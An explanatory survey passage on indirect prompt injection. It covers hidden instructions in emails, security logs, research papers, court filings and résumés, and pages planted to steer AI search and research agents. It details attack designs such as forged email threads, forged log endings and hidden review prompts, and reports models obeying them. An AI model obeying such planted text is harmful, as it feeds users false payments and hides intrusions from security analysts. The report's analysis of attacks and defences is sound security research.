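A cautious reader can ignore a false alert added to a summary, but a summary that has the expected form and the wrong facts is harder to guard against. In August 2026, Gibney tested this at the security firm Forcepoint, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. The email, about a meeting and an unpaid invoice, contained 537 visible characters and 472 hidden ones. The hidden text gave a different date and an amount more than five times as large, described the visible text as an outdated draft, and told the model not to mention the draft or the notice.

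Gibney built a simple summariser for the test, using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and decided in advance which facts to look for in each summary.

| Fact in the summary | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount, 46,200 euros | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time, 3 September at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
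| True deadline, 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

None of the ten altered summaries mentioned the hidden notice or a conflict between two versions. The attacker's text replaced the sender's visible text in these summaries, whereas in the Gemini demonstration it was added to the normal summary.

The summariser had no protection. Its program joined the email's headers and body into one piece of text, and its standing instructions only told the model to summarise the email. Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system and expects other models to behave similarly when used this way, but tested only one model.

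Ten successes out of ten are also weaker evidence than they appear. Even if the trials were independent, an attack that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten about one time in 20. These trials were not independent, because they all used the same email and a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 the model should write nearly the same summary each time. The test therefore shows that this email reliably misled this summariser, but not how many other emails would.

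The August email combined hidden text with commands to the model, so it was unclear whether the attack needed both. Forcepoint tested them separately in September. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the six test emails, which presented the false information in three ways, each with and without commands. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a more detailed account in Japanese, gives the results. The table shows how many summaries contained the false amount and date.

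| Presentation of the false information | Without commands | With commands |
|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| After 30 blank lines | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hidden | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Forcepoint made the emails look like a thread. The genuine message mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for 8,650 euros. Below it, in the same email, Forcepoint added a fake second message with its own sender, recipient, date and subject line. This message gave the review date as 3 September and the invoice amount as 46,200 euros. People often correct earlier messages in later ones, so it was reasonable for the model to use the newer figures. The ToxicRAG documents described earlier exploit this too, by presenting a falsehood as a correction.

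Commands did affect the rest of the summary. In all three versions that contained them, the four true facts that Forcepoint checked for disappeared. Without commands, 30 blank lines were enough to remove half of the true information. An attacker still gains something from commands, because a summary that reports both amounts lets the reader ask which is right.

A filter that looks for hidden text or suspicious commands would miss the version that is in plain view and contains no commands. But this version is also the least clearly an attack on the summariser, because a person who read the whole email would see the same forged message and might believe it, as they might believe an ordinary fraudulent invoice. Forcepoint did not compare the model with human readers, so the result shows only that a summariser passes on a forged message. The version with 30 blank lines is more troubling, because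 many people would stop reading before they reached the forgery.

The September test had the same limits as the August one. It used one mail program, a temperature of 0 and a summariser with no protection. The sixty successful runs came from only six emails, all with the same false figures.

### Phishing emails already in use

All of these cases were demonstrations. On 7 October 2026, the email security firm Barracuda reported that it had found phishing emails in actual use that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. One sample came from a public-sector domain and had the same address as sender and recipient, so it looked like internal correspondence. It contained a password-protected attachment, which many security programs can't scan, and the password was in the email.

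If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden instructions might lead their assistant to describe it as urgent in an inbox summary and prompt them to open it. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summariser to add a false priority task, which was to change the account into which the company pays a supplier. Forcepoint tested a similar attack, but with a false amount instead of the attacker's bank details.

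Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was. It described what an assistant could do with the instructions but gave no case of one that followed them. The finding is good evidence that criminals are trying the method, but it doesn't show how well the method works. Darktrace, another email security firm, wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) that such attacks had only a handful of confirmed victims so far.

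Hidden text in email is far more common than hidden instructions for summarisers. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks—not for humans, but AI* reported in May 2026 that phishers were padding their emails with long passages of harmless text in a tiny font to get them past AI spam filters. One email contained a whole romance novel. Luke Wescott of Sublime Security, which discovered the practice, had seen a few dozen different examples in one week but none that worked.

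Microsoft's figures are much larger. According to The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling* (2026), Microsoft's email filter normally detected one kind of invisible character about 21,000 times a day. In February 2026 the daily number jumped to more than 1.3 million, and within four more days it reached 2.5 million. An attacker can use these characters to write an instruction that people can't see. In this campaign, however, spammers mostly used them to split words such as "funding", so that a filter would read two meaningless pieces. Counting invisible characters would therefore greatly overstate the number of attacks on summarisers.

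Most of this evidence comes from security vendors. Barracuda and Forcepoint sell email security, and Permiso sells security products for AI systems. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), an earlier article on attacks against AI tools, includes an advertisement for the firm's email protection. These firms benefit if the attacks seem common or serious, which is a reason to be cautious about their claims on this, but it doesn't mean their tests are wrong. Permiso's test is the best supported, since Microsoft reproduced it and changed its products.

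### Summaries of security logs

Attackers can also put text in the logs that security staff use to detect them. A server keeps a log of the requests it receives, including the web address requested, the name of the visitor's browser and any username tried, all of which the visitor chooses. Some companies now have an LLM read these logs and summarise suspicious activity for an analyst. An attacker who tries to break in can therefore put an instruction for the LLM in the same request, and the server will log it.

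In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well this works. They generated 200 log entries for each test, 120 of them showing an attack such as an SQL injection, and added text to one field of each malicious entry. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then read the entries. The researchers tried four kinds of planted text.

- **Direct command:** an order to disregard earlier instructions and call the entry harmless.
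- **False authority:** a note that appears to come from the security team and approves the entry.
- **Forged ending:** a marker that makes the log appear to end, followed by a false verdict.
- **Imitation code:** a direct command with a prefix that makes it look like encoded data.

They tested these with four levels of protection. At the first, the program put the log fields into the prompt with no protection. At the second, it put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth used the tags without the filter and limited the output to a few fixed templates. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which the attack succeeded.

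| Planted text | No protection | Tagged fields | Tags and phrase filter | Tags and fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Forged ending | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Imitation code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forged ending succeeded in 96% of summaries without protection and in 38% with fixed templates. Templates prevent the model from repeating the attacker's words, but the model still chooses a template after reading the forged ending. The attack succeeded in 27% of summaries with the phrase filter, but each test had only 120 entries, so the difference between the two defences could be due to chance.

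The last row serves as a control. The paper has no test of the malicious entries without planted text, so some of the bad summaries might have been ordinary errors. But when imitation code was added to malicious entries, none of the summaries hid the attack, so the model could evidently summarise the entries correctly when the added text had no effect on it.

Summarising was riskier than the two other tasks that Pandey and Bhujang tested. When the model had no protection, the forged ending made it label only 17% of malicious entries as harmless and advise against action on 39%. False authority was the most effective attack on labelling, at 68%. A summary gives the planted text more chances to have an effect because the model must decide what to mention and how strongly to put it, whereas a label requires only one decision.

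Older studies did not accurately predict how this model would respond to direct commands. The researchers built a simple simulation from those studies' results, which predicted that direct commands would cause an unprotected model to label 92% of malicious entries as harmless, but the real figure was zero.

### Why a search for false labels misses the attack

Searching summaries for claims that an attack was harmless can miss these attacks. Pandey and Bhujang counted explicit harmless labels separately, and for the forged ending the rate was 0% at every level of protection, including the unprotected test in which 96% of summaries failed. The failed summaries left out the break-in attempt, described it in weaker terms or concluded that nobody needed to act.

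Suppose a log records an attempted SQL injection on a login page. These four invented summaries show what a search for the word "benign" would find.

| Summary | Effect on the analyst | Does the search raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| "A visitor attempted an SQL injection on the login page." | Learns of the attack | No |
| "A visitor sent an unusual request to the login page." | Probably moves on | No |
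| "The server handled several requests to the login page." | Learns nothing | No |
| "The request to the login page was benign." | Moves on | Yes |

The second and third summaries contain no false statements. To a program that checks only the summary, they look like reports of a quiet day, and most days are quiet. To detect the omissions, the program would have to check that every attack recorded in the log appears in the summary. That requires another way of finding the attacks, such as the pattern-matching rules that companies used before they had LLMs.

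The exact figure of 0% is open to question. The paper reports no explicit harmless labels for the forged ending, but it quotes one successful case in which the model wrote that the entry "has been classified as benign". The paper defines the rate only for the labelling task, so in the summary tests it may count something narrower than the presence of such wording. A search for "benign" would have found the quoted summary, so a word search might catch some of the failed summaries, but it can't catch an omission.

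The study covers one older model and artificial logs. Real logs cut off long entries and rearrange fields, which could damage planted text or make it more effective. The attackers also had only one attempt each, whereas a real attacker can easily send thousands of requests with different wording.

### Whether readers would notice

These attacks do harm only if a person believes the summary. Permiso argues that people trust a summary from Copilot more than the email behind it, because companies have trained them to be suspicious of emails but not of the company's own software. This may well be true, but Permiso did not test it, and the other experiments in this section measured only what the model wrote, not how readers judged it.

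Some manipulated summaries are much easier to notice than others. A pirate voice is obvious, and so is a sentence announcing a hidden warning. A false security alert looks out of place in a summary of an email about something else, but less so if the product sometimes shows real alerts in the same panel. If a summary is normal except for a wrong amount, a reader can't tell from the summary that the amount is wrong. In Forcepoint's August test, the email itself also looked normal apart from some extra space above the sign-off.

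A reader who opens the original email is more likely to notice that something is wrong. In the August test, they would see an amount that didn't match the summary. In the September version, where all the text was visible, they would see two amounts and could ask the sender which was right. But people use summaries to avoid opening the original. Greshake and colleagues expected the risk to be greatest when the source is difficult to check, for example because it is very long or in a foreign language.

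Even careful readers can fail to tell which version is true if both are plausible, as Pan and colleagues' crowdworkers did when they read false passages alongside the true one. Those workers could see all the texts and knew they had a question to answer, whereas someone skimming an inbox has only the summary and no reason to doubt it. The comparison is loose, because the crowdworkers were answering factual questions about unfamiliar subjects, while an employee may know roughly what a supplier usually charges.

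Permiso's claim would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could show the same false alert to one group at the bottom of an email and to another in an AI summary, then count how many people in each group clicked the link. They would also need a group that saw a genuine alert, since people who distrust every alert would ignore the genuine ones as well as the false ones. To test summaries that give a false payment amount, they could ask employees to approve payments and record how many opened the original email first.

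## Hidden instructions in research papers and court filings

Scientists may upload papers they are reviewing to a chatbot, and recruiters and lawyers may do the same with job applications and court filings. An author who wants a favourable judgement can hide a request for one in the document, and the model may follow it, just as it may follow hidden text in an email.

### Requests for good reviews

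In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported such requests in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most worked in computer science, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*. The magazine traces the practice to a November 2024 social media post in which Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at Nvidia, suggested that prompts in papers could help authors avoid harsh reviews by AI.

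Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint server arXiv for phrases typical of hidden prompts and found 18 papers that contained them, one more than Nikkei had found. The authors had hidden the prompts in white or microscopic type.

| Type of prompt | Papers | What it asks the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Write a favourable review, in some cases with no criticism |
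| Acceptance | 3 | Recommend the paper for its impact, rigour and novelty |
| Both | 2 | Praise the paper and recommend acceptance |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Praise four listed strengths and mention only trivial weaknesses |

The detailed outline is the most carefully designed of these. A review that follows it contains some criticism, such as a request for clearer wording, so an editor has less reason to suspect the review.

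Many of the prompts were identical, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from each other. Lin calls hiding prompts a questionable research practice, which is less serious than misconduct, partly because some authors may have copied a prompt without much thought.

The search could find only prompts with familiar wording, and only in papers whose authors had left them in. An author can put a prompt in the copy for reviewers and delete it before publication. Nick Brown, who looks for errors and misconduct in research, found a preprint with a tiny text box, the same colour as the graph, in one of its figures. The box was missing from the journal version, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026).

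Lin found no such prompts in published papers in July 2025, but at least one has since been published. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an article from a biomedical engineering journal after its authors confirmed that they had added a hidden prompt to a revised version (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*). The prompt was in white one-point type in the data availability statement, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). The publisher cited the breach of its policies as the reason, not any effect on a reviewer.

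### The authors' defence

One author caught in 2025 planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the prompt as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many journals forbid reviewers from uploading manuscripts to a chatbot, and reviewers who read the paper themselves never see the prompt. On this view, the prompt affects only people who are already breaking the rules.

Lin replies that a real trap wouldn't benefit the person who set it. It might instruct the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer at once. Following any of the 18 prompts would help the author. The prompts would also make poor traps, because a glowing review doesn't prove that an AI wrote it, and an author who receives one has little reason to complain.

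*Publish to Perish* (2025) distinguishes three aims an author might have in hiding a prompt: to get a very positive review, to make the model ignore the request for a review, or to detect that the reviewer used a model. The defence describes the third aim, but the prompts Lin found fit the first.

### Tests on AI reviewers

In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers in 5,600 trials at the University of Turin. They hid instructions in papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences, and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. All the papers dated from before November 2022, before capable chatbots were widely available. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the beginning of a paper had more influence than later ones.

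These rates show how often the chatbots obeyed, so they don't measure how often a rejection became an acceptance. They cover several kinds of instruction, and a paper already published at a leading conference might have received a good review anyway. Torrielli and colleagues report, however, that the instructions reliably changed the reviews' tone and recommendations.

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects in about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers. Hidden instructions made almost no difference to most frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when the instructions were wordy and appeared at the beginning or middle of a longer paper. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible.

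The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement, and the model a reviewer uses matters in practice. *Publish to Perish* assumes that a lazy reviewer would pick a free, well-known service, which may not run the strongest model available.

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* describes a medical study of three small models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers made four versions of one urology paper, one without flaws and three with a flaw in the methods, results or discussion. They compared the models' reviews with and without hidden praise, repeating each combination 30 times. According to Tomorrow's Publisher, recommendations to accept went from none to nearly all in some conditions, and the models became worse at finding the flaws. The effect on recommendations was large, but the study used only one paper and models that were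 already old by 2026.

How the reviewer words the request may also matter. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect on Gemini when the request explicitly asked for criticism. In the medical study, however, stricter requests did not consistently protect the models.

*Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a test on one of the real preprints. Perplexity, an AI search service, repeated the hidden recommendation word for word. ChatGPT at first recognised the preprint from news coverage and called the prompt an integrity violation, but responded far more enthusiastically after the testers slightly reworded it. A model could not recognise a new paper this way, because there would be no news coverage of it.

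### Traps set by conference organisers

Conference organisers can use the same technique to catch reviewers who break a ban on AI.

1. The organisers add a hidden instruction to each paper before sending it out. It tells any language model that reviews the paper to include certain phrases.
2. A reviewer who uploads the file may get a review containing those phrases and submit it without noticing.
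3. The organisers search the submitted reviews for the phrases.

In 2026, ICML, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to review other submissions, hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI. It caught about 2% of authors and rejected their papers, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*.

These reviews are the best evidence that hidden text reaches real reviewers' chatbots and changes what the reviewers submit, but they don't show that it changes verdicts. The organisers asked only for harmless phrases, and an author's request for praise might have worked less often. No published case shows that an author's hidden prompt turned a rejection into an acceptance.

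The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that NeurIPS used the same method in 2026, with phrases such as "The claims of the paper". An honest reviewer could easily write that, so a single phrase is weak evidence of AI use. Suppose an honest reviewer has a 2% chance of using each of two phrases, independently. Among 10,000 honest reviews, about 200 would contain the first phrase, but only about 4 would contain both. A strange combination of phrases would be even less likely to appear in an honest review, but a reviewer using AI might notice it and delete it.

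The trap can also harm innocent authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, converted a paper to Word and saw the hidden text. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper, but changed his mind when he found the same thing in a second one. The organisers have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise individual papers. Auer also objects that the method puts all reviewers under suspicion.

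Hidden instructions that organisers plant in papers to catch reviewers using AI will catch fewer people if chatbots get better at ignoring such instructions. The resistance that Wanjura and colleagues measured would protect a review from a dishonest author's hidden instructions, but it would also stop the organisers' instructions from revealing that the reviewer used AI.

The rules for reviewers vary. Lin cites a study of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% explicitly prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that another conference, AAAI-26, officially added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Authors there could be certain that an AI would read their papers, but the organisers ran the AI themselves, so they could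 check every file first, and the AI reviews gave no scores.

### A motion in a Connecticut court

On 24 July 2026, a man who was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer filed a motion containing hidden instructions for AI. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI Litigators Must Read Between the Lines Literally* describes this as apparently the first confirmed attack of its kind on an American court. The text was in white 3-point type, according to Security Affairs' *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*. It told any AI system reading the motion to agree with it and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against the plaintiff as an error.

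Judge Walter Spader noticed the text and ordered the plaintiff to explain it. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. The plaintiff said he had been checking whether the court used AI to read his filings. He had kept hiding messages after the court warned him, including one on the morning of the hearing saying he hoped nobody could see it. He said those messages were a joke, but Spader did not believe him.

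On 6 August, Spader withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper, but the lawsuit could continue. Spader wrote that the hidden text had affected no ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings, and that he was punishing the attempt.

Connecticut's new rule on AI only required people to verify what their own AI tools produced, and didn't mention text planted to mislead someone else's tool. Spader relied instead on the duty to be honest with the court and on the court's general power to protect its proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which is improper because the other side can't answer it.

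The decision also shows how such text could reach a court's AI. Spader used Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection. If a court translated a party's document the same way, any hidden text in it would also go into the model.

### Hidden text in job applications

The best figures on how often people hide instructions in documents come from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used two detectors to search 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ.

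The first looks for text that a person could hardly see, such as type smaller than 4 points or text in almost the same colour as its background. Computers store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, so the difference between two colours is

distance = √[(*R*₁ − *R*₂)² + (*G*₁ − *G*₂)² + (*B*₁ − *B*₂)²]

The detector flags any text whose colour is at a distance below 15 from the background colour. For example, very pale grey (250, 250, 250) on white (255, 255, 255) has a distance of √75, or about 9, while a slightly darker grey (240, 240, 240) has a distance of about 26 and is not flagged. A language model then classifies each flagged passage as an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as part of a watermark.

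The second detector looks for text that is in the file but not visible on its pages. A program extracts all the text and turns each page into an image. A model that can read images then compares the extracted text with the page images.

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on 62,029 of the résumés and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
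| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

They used the first detector on the full collection, as it took 1.35 seconds per résumé instead of about 25. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. If its accuracy was the same throughout the collection, about 1,750 of these were real cases.

Zhang and colleagues treat 1% as a lower bound, but the number of missed cases is uncertain. Finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged would include about 1,800 missed cases, more than twice as many as the detectors found.

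More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no hidden instructions, only hidden keywords or experience, such as a list of skills in white type. Indirect prompt injection, as defined here, requires an instruction, so the study found roughly 140 cases of it, or one résumé in 1,400. Hidden keywords are also older than LLM screening. In the hireEZ dataset that goes back to 2019, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text until the end of 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

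Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* instead reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. This seems to refer to the estimated number of manipulated résumés, which grew because hireEZ received more résumés. The share of résumés that were manipulated fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% in the dataset covering those months.

The 1% figure counts attempts, and there is little evidence about their effect on hiring. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) mentions an applicant who said he got an interview within 24 hours of hiding a prompt in his résumé, but he might have got it anyway. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect in controlled experiments. Hidden prompts reliably moved candidates up the ranking when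 the candidates were similar and few of them used hidden prompts. The advantage shrank as more candidates used them, and disappeared when the practice became widespread.

### What a comparison with the visible page can miss

Journals and courts could use the same comparison as the second résumé detector. In the version Lin recommends, a program uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from images of the pages, then compares it with the text in the file. A hidden sentence appears only in the file. OCR misreads formulas and tiny labels in figures, so the program has to ignore small differences and look for whole phrases missing from the OCR text. The comparison also finds hidden keywords, which a search for suspicious commands would miss. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, two existing prompt injection detectors found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés.

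The comparison can't detect manipulation in visible text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) raised AI review scores by rewording a paper's abstract without changing its scientific content. On a 10-point scale, the strongest version of the attack added 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It succeeded in about 38% of cases, and in more than half of those where the AI had first recommended rejection. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar. It is also hard to forbid, because authors have long polished their abstracts to impress reviewers.

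## Web pages and links made to steer AI search and assistants

Companies rework their web pages to rise in search results, and many now do the same for AI assistants that search the web. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO). An assistant with web search is a RAG system whose collection is the open web, so an attacker can add a document to that collection just by publishing a page. Another method bypasses search and uses a link to insert a sentence into the notes an assistant keeps about its user.

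### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little effort it takes to plant a page. He describes the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published a ranking of technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. The rest of the list mixed invented people with real reporters who had agreed to appear.

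The trick took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers above Google's search results) were repeating the ranking as fact. Germain wrote a similar article about traffic police who are good with hula hoops. When his interviewer searched for the topic during their conversation, the AI Overview named two of the officers he had invented.

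Germain doesn't say how many times he asked each question or how many answers repeated his claims. The experiment shows that one obscure page can supply an assistant's whole answer, but not how often this would work on a subject people ask about. He also reports real cases, including reviews of a medical product that came from a company's fake study and financial advice drawn from sponsored articles.

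Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest, but the assistant she was trying to fool still named him. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim appeared on more pages by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say it was false.

### Questions on which little has been written

Gizmodo points out that search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists is a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate. Suppose an assistant reads five pages before answering. If the question is about Plato's main ideas, thousands of pages compete for those five places, and a planted page that gets one will be contradicted by the other four. But the planted page may be the only match for a question nobody else has written about. The main PoisonedRAG test resembles this second case, since planted passages filled nearly all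 the places.

Germain similarly advises readers to trust assistants on common knowledge, where many sources agree, but much less on product recommendations, local businesses and recent news. A new product or small firm may have no independent coverage. Notopoulos's failure fits this explanation, since Germain had already published on her topic.

Customer-service numbers are another likely target, because a brand's number may appear on only a few pages. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came across accounts on Chinese platforms whose article titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. They excluded these accounts as a separate operation, so they did not measure how often assistants repeat the numbers.

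### A network of paid rankings

Tang and colleagues studied a business that places promotional articles for paying clients. They first ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. They then collected the names of other clients from the accounts that published these articles, searched three Chinese platforms for those names, and looked for signs of coordination, such as shared titles and posts about the same client on the same day. They judged 3,755 accounts to be part of the network and analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

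The researchers ordered two paid articles themselves and inferred which of the others were paid. An annotator agreed with their labels on 89% of 153 articles, but the agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

The median account on Bilibili, the main platform, had nine followers, so the articles evidently weren't written for human followers. Many of the accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts. In 2024, 16% of the promotional articles on the network's core Bilibili accounts ranked or recommended products in a category, usually with the client at the top. The share rose to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

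The researchers then asked nine assistants for recommendations in categories the network targeted, and traced the pages the assistants cited. The strictest count includes only pages written by a network account. The broadest also includes copies on other sites and any page that names the client, including genuine coverage. In a second test, they asked eight assistants about the categories of 14 other clients and recorded whether each answer named the client or a leading brand outside the network. The table gives percentages for five of the assistants.

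| Assistant | Cited pages, strict count | Cited pages, broad count | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18 | 38 | 46 | 76 |
| Gemini | 2 | 18 | 64 | 79 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 16 | 43 | 62 |
| 360 AI Search | 1 | 15 | 74 | 64 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 5 | 36 | 64 |
| All tested | 4.5 | 20 | 52 | 68 |

The paper concludes that every assistant cites the network. For ChatGPT, the only evidence is the broad count, because the researchers found neither a page by a network account nor a recognisable copy among its citations. The questions also came from categories the network was trying to influence, so these shares would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

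It is harder to tell whether the articles changed the recommendations. Tang and colleagues don't know how often the assistants would have named the clients without the campaign, and some clients had independent coverage. Clients that published more were not named more often. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it and 15% of the time when none did, but a popular brand would tend to appear in both the pages and the answers even if the pages had no effect.

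The case of one bicycle maker is better evidence of influence than any of the percentages. The network published 1,185 articles naming the brand, and many of them described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the client as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, the same hierarchy appeared in two of its three answers. Of the 98 references behind the answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in the title.

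In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights programme showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind within days. The network kept publishing afterwards but changed its style. On its core Bilibili accounts, the share of promotional articles with titles promising a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles asking a buyer's question became more common. The network may have been trying to avoid detection, or its clients may have wanted something different. Either way, a filter trained to spot ranking articles would have caught a smaller share of its promotional articles.

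### Wording a page for the model

Other researchers have altered pages under controlled conditions to see what makes a model choose a source. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced GEO to research in 2024, found that authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics could affect whether a page appeared in a generated answer. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) reviews later work, including attacks by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr that biased the preferences of two working products, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. It also cites a finding that AI search systems filter out older search-engine tricks when they retrieve pages, but that text aimed at the model that writes the answer still works.

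These studies mostly assume that the model will see the altered page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, looked at how an attacker might make sure that it does. A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches and writes a long report from the results, and the attacker can't predict the searches. But they found that different searches on one topic often return the same Reddit thread or YouTube video, so an attacker can add a comment there instead of trying to get a new page noticed.

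They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o mini. For each topic and agent, they took the user-written page that came up most often. When that page came up again, a program added about 13 words to its excerpt in the search results, without changing anything on the live web. The added words recommended something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin.

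The planted text reached the agents in 57–76% of runs. When it did, 38–51% of reports mentioned the fictitious name. The paper's abstract presents the second range as a share of all reports, but the overall rate is the product of the two:

P(mention) = P(text reaches the agent) × P(mention, if it does)

For the agent Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31%.

A real attacker might succeed less often, because the search engine may leave a comment added to a long thread out of its excerpt. The researchers also picked their target pages from the agents' own search records, while an attacker would have to guess them from similar searches. In a second test, they addressed the first problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads with the planted text at the end. The text made up at most 4% of the thread, and 30–53% of the reports written from such threads still mentioned the name.

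The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. Once the agents had received the planted text, they mentioned an invented alternative to a roadside-assistance club in 67–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. For weight-loss supplements, hardly any user-written page came up repeatedly, so an attacker had almost nowhere to plant text. A planted comment needs a topic with a popular discussion, whereas a new page, as in the hot-dog case, has the best chance on a topic nobody has written about.

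After early publicity about the study, the moderators of a medical supplements forum realised that someone was targeting the forum, and they changed their rules. The researchers then tested 460 questions about poorly studied supplements, and reports recommended their fake compound 10% of the time.

The researchers didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have meant planting falsehoods on the live web. They found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's research reports were to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's. Excluding such pages blocks the attack but made the open-source agents' reports worse. Simple checks for unusual text did not reliably find the planted words.

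### What Google and OpenAI did

Germain says both companies told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google changed its definition of spam, according to the marketing agency SEO Sherpa's *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole That Gurus Have Been Selling*. Google's published policy now covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A page that breaks the policy can lose its place in the search results.

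Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian report on the BBC's follow-up, says a Google spokesperson called the change a clarification and said the company had long applied its spam protections to AI answers. It also mentions signs that Google and others were increasing their efforts, but evidence that people were still using the same techniques. Lily Ray, the search consultant who had tipped off Germain, advised people to assume they are being manipulated until better systems exist.

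Google has since updated its spam filters more often. At an event for website owners, it said it did this because there is much more new content than before, and that it uses AI to catch more of the spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*). None of these accounts measures whether a page like Germain's now works less often.

### From a button to an assistant's memory

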